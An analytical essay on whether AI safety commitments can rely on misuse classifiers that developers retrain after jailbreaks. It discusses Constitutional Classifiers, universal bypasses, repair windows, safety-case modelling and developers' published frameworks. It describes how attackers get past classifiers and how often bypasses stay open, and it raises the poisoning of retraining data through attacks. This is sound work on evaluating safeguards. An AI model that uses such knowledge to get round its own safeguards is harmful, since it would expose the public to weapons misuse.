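# Should AI safety commitments rest on misuse classifiers that adversaries can retrain?

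## Capability thresholds, misuse classifiers and why classifiers are retrained

A misuse classifier is a model that checks requests to an AI system and the system's answers, and blocks or flags those that would help cause serious harm. Some AI developers rest their safety commitments on such classifiers. These commitments are published promises to apply stated safeguards, or to hold back a model, when a stated condition is met.

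In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model it had "made safe for general use", largely by adding classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It released the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Those safeguards therefore determined whether Anthropic considered the model safe enough for the public. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, in part to defend against new attacks. When it finds an attack that gets past its classifiers, it can train the next ones on examples modelled on that attack.

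The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* (June 2026) pointed out that if people can easily get past a model's safeguards, the public model carries the same risk that kept the unguarded version off the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said that a model's potential for misuse in a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The essay also acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

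### From a capability threshold to a required safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety commitment takes effect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It had found thresholds in every policy it examined for the first edition in 2024.

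The most important example here is help with known biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary framework that the company still listed as current on its policy page in early December. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold covers weapons that already exist, and a separate one covers new weapons. Knowledge of biology alone does not bring a model to the threshold, which depends on whom the model would help and how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the people of concern as individuals or small groups with limited resources, who lack the training of the specialists a state programme can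 hire.

The developer tests a new model on stand-in tasks, since nobody can run the real ones, and asks outside specialists to probe it. If the developer concludes that the model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule this out, it applies stricter protections. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, those protections had to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and Anthropic chose classifiers as its main way to meet this requirement.

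Anthropic first applied these stricter safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that the model needed them but could not rule it out. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been far enough below the threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on the stand-in tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Anthropic therefore switched the safeguards on as a precaution, at first for biological weapons only, and reserved the option of removing them if further tests showed the model to be below the threshold. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* noted at the time that, without regulation from Congress, this voluntary policy was among the few constraints on any AI company.

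The classifiers began as a precaution, but by August 2026 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. A classifier failure now would expose a model that its developer has concluded is dangerous, whereas the model exposed by a failure in 2025 might not have been dangerous enough to matter.

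Anthropic also used the threat model to decide what the classifier has to stop. Making such a weapon is a long process that often fails, and after consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic expected an untrained attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A bypass, often called a jailbreak, is any way of getting a harmful answer past the safeguards. An attacker who needs months of guidance would want a universal bypass, which works across most harmful questions in a domain. Anthropic's safeguards therefore aim to stop universal bypasses rather than to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic concedes that it may be wrong about this, and that a short exchange might give some attackers a usable plan. If so, a classifier could stop universal bypasses and still let through the help those attackers need.

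### What the classifier does that refusal training does not

Before classifiers, the usual safeguard was refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Developers still use it as a baseline, but the same network holds the dangerous knowledge and controls its release, so an attacker who gets the model to stop refusing can access all of that knowledge at once.

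A misuse classifier moves the decision about whether to refuse a request from the model to a separate system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model alone refused 14% of attacks that had been kept out of the training data. Adding classifiers raised the refusal rate above 95%. These were all attempts to get past safeguards, so the 14% doesn't show how the model would treat a plainly worded dangerous request.

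The method starts from a written list of rules, which the researchers call a constitution, that defines permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers vary these by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known bypass techniques, then train another language model to distinguish permitted from forbidden content. When the threat changes, they can revise the rules, generate new examples and train again.

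One classifier can judge the user's request before the model answers, and another can check the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a cutoff. Sharma and colleagues used both. Their design can miss harmful answers that look innocent when read without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request.

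Reading everything twice takes extra compute, and the exchange classifier used about 50% more than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a less compute-intensive screen in front of it. In one version, the screen passed roughly a tenth of the traffic on to the exchange classifier. Because the screen refused nothing itself, it could flag some harmless exchanges without blocking them. In the final system, the screen is a probe, a small calculation performed on the guarded model's own internal activity, so part of the classifier is no longer strictly a separate model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system adds about 1% in compute.

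Developers also choose what happens after a classifier fires. Early systems refused the request. Fable 5 instead hands it to a less capable model and tells the user so. Other classifiers only flag exchanges, and do so after the conversation has moved on. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which Claude gives a short safety assessment after each of its own responses, with a score that human reviewers use to decide what to read first.

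The classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can turn it off for vetted customers or replace it without changing the model. Anthropic, for instance, offers its most capable model for cybersecurity and biology research only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. But a classifier protects only the service, so a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would have the model without the classifier.

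### False alarms, misses and rare events

A classifier can block or flag a harmless exchange (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). With a given classifier, the developer can lower the cutoff to catch more harmful exchanges, but this also blocks or flags more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues first chose a tolerable refusal rate for their exchange classifier, 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then set the cutoff to match and tested the classifier's resistance to attackers at that setting.

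A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are harmful (an invented figure, but serious attempts to build a weapon are presumably rare). The classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless conversations. Even if it also caught all 10 harmful ones, only about one flag in a thousand would point to real harm.

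Better classifiers raise fewer false alarms. Sharma and colleagues reported that their 2025 system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, which would mean 38,000 false alarms in this example's 10 million conversations. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, which would be about 5,000 conversations. Almost all of these would still be harmless conversations with people such as students, nurses and novelists, so a developer could not treat a flag as proof of bad intent.

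In the example, a classifier that caught all ten harmful conversations would raise about 10,010 flags and one that caught none would raise about 10,000, so nobody could tell them apart from the totals. A low flag rate is therefore good evidence that a classifier is tolerable to use, but almost no evidence that it catches harmful conversations. Evidence about false negatives has to come mainly from people who deliberately attack the system and report what got through.

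Adding a second classifier helps to a limited extent. The self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the example, that rate would mean 100,000 false alarms, which is tolerable if the flags are only used to rank conversations for review and no user is interrupted. But the 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both classifiers missed.

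A false-positive rate also depends on how the developer defines "harmless". Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including some that were very likely benign, as a safety margin. Across all topics, the safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions. The company defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope it has set. Virology and toxicology are inside that scope, so the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions by design, and those blocks would not count as false positives. Two developers could therefore publish the same false-positive rate while blocking very different numbers of legitimate users.

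### Fixed and retrained classifiers

A fixed classifier does not change after release, so its test results still apply to the version in use, which helps anyone judging a commitment. But attackers can practise against it for as long as it is deployed, and a universal bypass, once found, keeps working for everyone who learns of it. Retraining means updating a classifier after release with examples drawn from new attacks. This lets developers adapt the defence, but they can no longer assume that earlier test results apply to the updated classifier.

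Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives test results that support retraining classifiers. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier round of attacks and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on those variations, and tested it on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a determined newcomer's would. Anthropic also expects that some future attacks will get around this kind of retraining entirely.

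The repair also raised the share of false positives on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Updates can also make a classifier less restrictive. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Both kinds of update change what the classifier blocks for ordinary users and attackers alike.

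In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers". Developers retrain classifiers mainly because such attackers keep finding new bypasses, which a classifier will probably keep missing if it has no examples of them. But those examples come from attacks that outsiders chose to write, so outsiders gain some influence over what the next classifier blocks and allows.

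## Working out how much a commitment depends on its classifier

Outsiders' influence over a classifier matters only as much as the safety commitment depends on that classifier. A first estimate of this dependence comes from listing every safeguard the developer relies on for a particular model, leaving out the classifier, and asking whether the developer could still justify the release by its own standard. If it could, the classifier is a useful extra and a bad update would be a minor problem. Otherwise, the commitment is only as reliable as the classifier and the process that keeps it up to date.

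The list needs care because several entries can turn out to describe the same classifier. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic summarised the protections against chemical and biological misuse of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It used real-time classifiers and tested them through red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report bypasses). It also fixed the bypasses it found, vetted customers who wanted exemptions from the classifiers, searched for universal bypasses in wide circulation, and guarded the model's weights against theft.

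Without the classifiers, most of the measures on that list would serve little purpose. The bug bounty would have little to test, nobody would need an exemption, and the people fixing bypasses would have no classifier to retrain. The theft controls would still work, but they don't stop customers from misusing the service. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterward, so it could still ban an account, though perhaps only after the user had read the answers.

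The same report suggests how Anthropic would judge such a release. Anthropic kept an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, under lighter protections, for which the summary lists only harmlessness training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry. Without its classifiers, Opus 4.6 would have had protections not much better than Sonnet 4's, despite having more dangerous knowledge.

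A written list can also overstate where the classifier runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that contractors' chats had run without the biological classifiers for eleven months. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic could presumably identify them, so the gap is weak evidence about what an open release without classifiers would lead to. But it is a good reason to ask which services each safeguard covers.

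### What the three developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all tie protection against misuse to a capability threshold. Anthropic includes a classifier in its plan, while the other two companies promise a result without specifying how they will achieve it. The table compares their commitments on biological misuse.

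| Developer | Misuse threshold | Required protection | Does the promise name a classifier? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining and deploying known weapons | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | Yes, in the company's own plan | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
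| OpenAI | "High" capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise the risk before release | No, it states an outcome | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | An "acceptable" level of remaining risk, with a safety case | No, it gives examples of possible safeguards | An unnamed "governance function" |

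Anthropic's policy contains both the company's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two are easy to confuse. In the plan, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving a set of protections that includes "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The strong argument is in the recommendations, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee, so it is not a binding promise.

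The recommendation calls for restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations of the usage rules, so it doesn't require a classifier. A developer could in principle satisfy it by catching and banning abusers fast enough.

OpenAI has a second, higher threshold called "Critical", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as capability that could create unprecedented routes to severe harm. At that threshold, the company must have safeguards in place during development as well as at release. A classifier on the public service does not cover a model that is still inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. If Astra did have that capability, a classifier on the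 public service alone could not have met OpenAI's standard.

Once a model reaches the threshold, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each step. The safeguards behind it "may include" safety training, monitoring, user verification, bug bounties, and the detection and patching of bypasses. Google doesn't identify the governance function that approves the safety case, so an outsider can't tell whether it is a committee or a single executive, or whether it includes the people who built the safeguards.

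A company's decision to release a model can also depend on its rivals' safeguards. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected, since releasing a similarly capable model would probably add little risk. By that reasoning, Google could approve a release with no working classifier if another company had already released an equally dangerous model. OpenAI has also said it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

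Anthropic allows a similar argument, but if the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must explicitly approve the Risk Report. An assessor should run the test both with and without rivals' models. A release that passes only when rivals' models are counted may add little danger, but its passing isn't evidence that the developer's own safeguards work.

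### From required safeguards to a strong argument

Anthropic's promise used to be firmer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the original 2023 policy set "AI Safety Levels", each with its own required mitigations. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement those mitigations before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable.

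Anthropic was already moving away from fixed lists in October 2024, when it revised its requirements for the third safety level to specify the standard to meet and leave itself free to choose the techniques. Its February 2026 policy made a more basic change, dropping the promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

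It also stopped listing the controls that future models would need, an approach it had found "overly rigid". It preferred to specify the argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should cover. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

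For known weapons, the recommendation now calls for a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The policy doesn't define "reliably" or "sustainably". On a natural reading, a bypass is reliable if it works for question after question, and sustainable if it keeps working long enough for the attacker to finish the project. A bypass that produces one answer, or that works for an afternoon before a retrained classifier blocks it, would not breach the standard.

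Under the current wording, the developer can meet the standard even if attackers repeatedly bypass the classifier, as long as the developer notices quickly and its repairs hold. Retraining is therefore part of what the developer promises. The test needs a variation in which the classifier stays as it was on release day and only the retraining is removed, to estimate how long the release would remain justified. If the answer is a few weeks, the commitment depends on the update process at least as much as on the classifier that passed the original tests.

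As early as October 2024, Anthropic planned to update its real-time classifiers regularly with data from its monitoring system, incident response, bug bounties and red-teaming. These classifiers were one of four layers of protection it outlined, along with access controls, slower monitoring classifiers, and rapid response to new bypasses.

Requiring an argument has an advantage over requiring a list. If a bypass for its classifier were circulating freely, a developer could still truthfully tick off "classifier installed", but it could not honestly argue that the classifier was hard to circumvent. But people disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks third parties should eventually judge these arguments. For now, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make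 the final decision.

Anthropic's plan still has one fixed requirement, the minimum set by its initial Constitutional Classifiers. That minimum dates from 2025 and hasn't risen, even though Anthropic now treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known weapons, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes. Anthropic evidently wants more than this minimum for its next models, since Amodei wrote in November 2026 that its classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones. The company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

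The argument may also have to cover much stronger attackers. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends safeguards that cover every user and team, including those backed by leading states, and that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to bypass reliably. A classifier that stops only amateurs would fall well short of that standard.

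It's not clear that this higher standard applies to any model on sale. Anthropic based its determination on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, as Zinner also noted, it had published an assessment that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Anthropic has made some preparations for stronger attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of finding bypasses of its biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined.

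### One model, two sets of customers

Fable and Mythos, which share one underlying model, are the closest thing to a real-world run of the test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they cost the same, and the company can offer Fable to all users because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Anthropic has kept this arrangement since June, although government directives at one point took both models off the market (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*).

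Anthropic offers the model to everyone with the classifiers, as Fable, but offers it without them, as Mythos, only to organisations it has vetted. This suggests that Anthropic does not think Fable's other protections, which include refusal training and 30-day retention of traffic, are enough for the public on their own. If it did, it would have little reason to make Mythos customers apply.

The comparison is imperfect because Mythos has a safeguard that Fable lacks, which is that Anthropic vets the organisations that use it. Vetting replaces the classifiers, so nobody has seen what would happen if Anthropic offered the model to the public with neither. But Mythos does show that if Fable's classifiers failed badly, Anthropic could still keep a promise about safety by restricting the model to vetted organisations. It probably couldn't keep that promise while serving the general public.

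Someone who read only the *Responsible Scaling Policy* would miss much of this. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but it has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic assesses cyber risk in a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The cybersecurity classifiers separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 at launch, so an assessor has to read the release announcements as well as the policy.

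### Which promises the law enforces

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies mitigations, and reviews their adequacy when deciding on a release. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require classifiers or set a standard for their robustness, so a developer that promises a modest safeguard and delivers it has followed its framework.

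A developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its *Preparedness Framework* to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

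Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones is in its voluntary policy. Breaking that promise might also breach California's duty to follow a published framework, depending on what Anthropic's compliance framework promises. Misleading the public about the promise could be unlawful either way, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

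The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the European Commission now has powers to inspect models. The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which signatories can use to demonstrate compliance, comes closest to a legal standard for classifiers. Signatories commit to making their mitigations sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one possible measure, alongside others such as refusal training and staged access. A developer could therefore comply without a classifier, but it would struggle to comply if it relied on one that attackers routinely beat.

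New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed also barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what its developer had promised, but later amendments removed that ban. GovAI points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three regimes, which may be why the American laws mostly hold developers to standards they wrote themselves.

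### Whether promising an outcome avoids the problem

A defender of these frameworks could reply that they commit Google and OpenAI to reducing risk to a certain level by whatever means work, so they don't depend on any one mechanism. If classifiers stopped working, the commitment would still hold, and the companies could meet it by using another method or withdrawing the model.

This reading of the documents is mostly right, and it is a reason to apply the test to each release separately. Google, for example, may skip its usual capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. A classifier might hardly matter for such a release. A developer that discovers its classifier has failed and promptly withdraws the model may also have honoured its framework, at least from then on.

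But the outcome is almost impossible to observe directly. Catastrophic attacks are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, and the developer has to rely on tests of the safeguards instead. Google's example of suitable evidence is a test result suggesting that the model refuses often enough, and resists bypasses well enough, that attackers are unlikely to succeed. If the tested system includes a classifier, the claim about the outcome depends on that classifier, even if the framework never mentions one.

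The freedom to change mechanisms also helps little without a good substitute. Refusal training alone stopped few of the attacks in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Detecting and banning abusers works only if the developer acts before they get what they need. Vetting every user would end general release. Any of these might be the right response to a failed classifier, but none would keep the same model publicly available at the same level of risk.

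Outcome promises are also hard to enforce. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called OpenAI's standard for High capability "super vague" and found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. Had OpenAI promised a classifier that stopped a stated share of attacks, one bad test result could show that it had broken the promise. Under the actual wording, its leadership could see the same result and still decide that the risk was low enough. Any fixed number would go out of date as attackers improve, which is a good reason not to set one. But a developer that wants this flexibility should at least state, for each release, which safeguards its conclusion depends on and what evidence would change that conclusion.

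## Stating the safety claim and testing it against attackers

Outsiders can test a developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate when the developer specifies the attacker, the harm, the help the attacker would need from the model, the failure rate it will tolerate and the period the claim covers. If the developer says only that its safeguards are adequate, no result would prove it wrong.

Leaving out any one of these makes the claim very hard to refute. If the developer hasn't specified the attacker, it can dismiss a successful bypass as the work of someone unusually skilled. If it hasn't stated a tolerated failure rate, it can call every failure an isolated case.

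The choice of attacker also limits what a test can show. Anthropic warned in August 2026 that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A classifier that stops amateurs might do little to slow those programmes.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the developer first turns a usage rule into a requirement. For example, a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so, preferably with the attackers and assumptions written down. The developer then lists its safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers off the system, and "maintenance" safeguards, which include retraining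 a classifier, keep the others effective over time.

Next the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work, and has outsiders collect or check some of it. The developer also plans regular reassessments, since a classifier that was robust at release may not stay robust. Finally it decides whether the evidence and the plan together are enough, and writes down why. The institute lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

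### A misuse safety case, step by step

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, worked through this process for an imaginary developer. The developer's model could give attackers real help if it had no safeguards, so the developer can't use the simplest kind of safety case, which argues that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability case. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards keep the model's risk low.

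The claim at the top is that the guarded model doesn't raise the expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold, T. The developer might measure T in expected deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support it:

1. The model could push the risk above T only by helping novices along one named route to harm.
2. As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, this help won't push the risk above T.
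3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

For the first claim, the developer relies on experts who have studied the model's results on tests of dangerous capabilities. The second claim takes much more work to support, because the developer has to show that it can correct a problem within a month of spotting it, that its tests don't understate the risk a month ahead, and that the current forecast is below T.

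The tests measure how much effort it takes to get harmful help from the model. Specialists write a set of harmful requests representative of what a novice would need to ask, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards).

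Account bans need separate treatment because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for bypasses. The developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks.

The developer then estimates whether that much effort would put attackers off. In simplified form, the calculation is:

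*added harm per year = attempts per year × damage per successful attempt × increase in the average chance of success*

The average depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and the safeguards work by making each stage take longer. Suppose a novice could get 60 useful answers from an unguarded model in 30 days, and that getting them past the safeguards takes 45 extra days (all figures here are invented). The novice then has the same chance of success on day 75 as they would have had on day 30 without the safeguards. If most novices give up by day 50, the safeguards remove much of the added danger, but they would remove very little if the bypass took only two extra days.

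Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices start their projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal bypass makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually because the projects take months. In their example run, risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that needed one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access would have acted in time.

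The one-month limit makes this safety case useful for judging retrained classifiers because it gives the developer a deadline for repairs and a reason for choosing that deadline. The paper calls the month itself arbitrary, however. A month would be far too slow if a universal bypass let someone cause mass harm within days, and the paper leaves such fast-moving threats as an open problem.

Many of the supporting claims still depend on expert judgement about whether the requests are representative, how many people would attempt an attack, and whether the model's assumptions are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues describe the model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also dismiss poisoning in a single sentence, although their hypothetical developer adds newly found bypasses to its training data every 24 hours.

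Anthropic had taken a different view in its May 2025 safeguards report. It thought nobody could yet put a confident number on the risk of catastrophe, so it interpreted its own standard qualitatively, as finding the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. Its scepticism about estimating expected deaths seems right, because there is so little data on such attacks. But a developer doesn't need to know how many people would die in an attack to measure how often bypasses appear and how long repairs take, and Anthropic did publish an estimate of roughly that kind.

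The table sets the imaginary developer's claim beside the one Anthropic made in its February 2026 Risk Report.

| Part of the claim | Clymer and colleagues' example | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 | Individuals or small groups with limited resources |
| Harm | Large-scale harm by one named route | Catastrophic use of known chemical or biological weapons |
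| Help needed | Steady help with a project lasting more than two weeks | Dozens of answers over weeks or months |
| Tolerated failure | Expected yearly harm below T | Effective public universal bypasses available on at most one day in 5 to 10 (an expectation, not a promise) |
| Period | The whole deployment, with forecasts a month ahead | No end date, with a new report expected every three to six months |

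### Anthropic's estimate of how often a bypass would be available

Because Anthropic expects attackers to need guidance over a long project, its main concern is a universal bypass that preserves the quality of the model's answers and that anyone can find with an internet search. Such bypasses already exist for the refusal training in most models, so an attacker facing no classifiers could use any of them.

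In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that these public bypasses would "generally be available for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". When it reviewed that estimate in February 2026, it knew of no public universal bypass since launching its upgraded classifiers nine months earlier. The firms it pays to search criminal forums hadn't found any either, though it acknowledged that they might not have gotten into the right forums.

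Bounty participants and outside testers had found some bypasses privately. Anthropic had fixed all except the most recent, but it admitted that these "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", without saying how long. It concluded that its models' contribution to this risk was "very low but not negligible".

If a bypass works one day in 10, it works on 9 days of a 90-day project. At one day in 5, it works on 18. Whether either rate is tolerable depends on whether the attacker can save questions for those days. Suppose the project needs 60 answers and the attacker can get five on each day that a bypass works (these figures are also invented). Nine days would yield 45 answers, which is too few, but 18 days would yield 90, which is more than enough.

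Anthropic expects an attacker's questions to come up one at a time, as the attacker tries an answer in practice, fails, and has to ask again, perhaps on a day when no bypass works. Clymer and colleagues make the related assumption that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains little from extra ones. Anthropic concedes that an attacker could wait for a bypass and then ask for a complete plan in one sitting, which would break both assumptions.

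The estimate also depends heavily on repair time, even if the classifier stays equally hard to break. Suppose one effective public bypass appears every 60 days. If each repair takes 6 days, the system is open 10% of the time, which is within Anthropic's estimate. A 12-day repair leaves it open 20% of the time, which is the limit of that estimate. A 30-day repair leaves it open 50% of the time, or about 45 days of a 90-day project, and a 60-day repair leaves it open all the time.

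Thirty days is a plausible repair time. In 2025 Anthropic said it could often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness exposed by an attack might take weeks to months. It also gave its Responsible Scaling Officer 30 days to investigate and correct any change that could seriously weaken its safety argument. A developer that met that deadline every time could still leave the system vulnerable for half the year if a new bypass appeared every two months.

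Anthropic could fairly reply that the slow repairs were for private bypasses, which its one-in-5-to-10 estimate doesn't cover. It would presumably act faster if a bypass were circulating online, since public availability is one of the factors that determine its response time. But if a bounty participant can find a bypass, someone else might find the same one and not report it. That person could use it every day until it was fixed, and the public availability rate would still be zero.

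Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking this unlikely. First, even extensive testing finds few universal bypasses, and most of those seem to make the model's answers considerably worse. Second, many bypasses exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known bypass may also block unreported ones. Both reasons are sensible, but the second applies only after the fix is deployed.

A classifier can also stop protecting the model without being bypassed. If Anthropic's output classifiers go down and harmful requests get answers, the company treats this as similar to, but somewhat worse than, a period when a universal bypass is available. The gap in coverage of contractors' chats, which The Next Web put at 133 million exchanges, lasted far longer than any repair time considered above, so the calculation should count outages separately.

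### What attackers achieved in tests

The exposure calculation depends on how often new bypasses appear. Tests can help estimate this rate, but only if they measure something relevant to it.

The refusal rates given earlier for the first Constitutional Classifiers mean that the classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. That average is useful for comparing two systems on the same attacks, but it doesn't show how reliably any one method works. An attacker who needs dozens of answers would find a method that worked every time far more useful than one that worked once in 23 tries on unrelated questions.

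Anthropic therefore also had people search for universal bypasses. It invited 405 testers to attack an early version. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none found a universal bypass that got the model to answer most of the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

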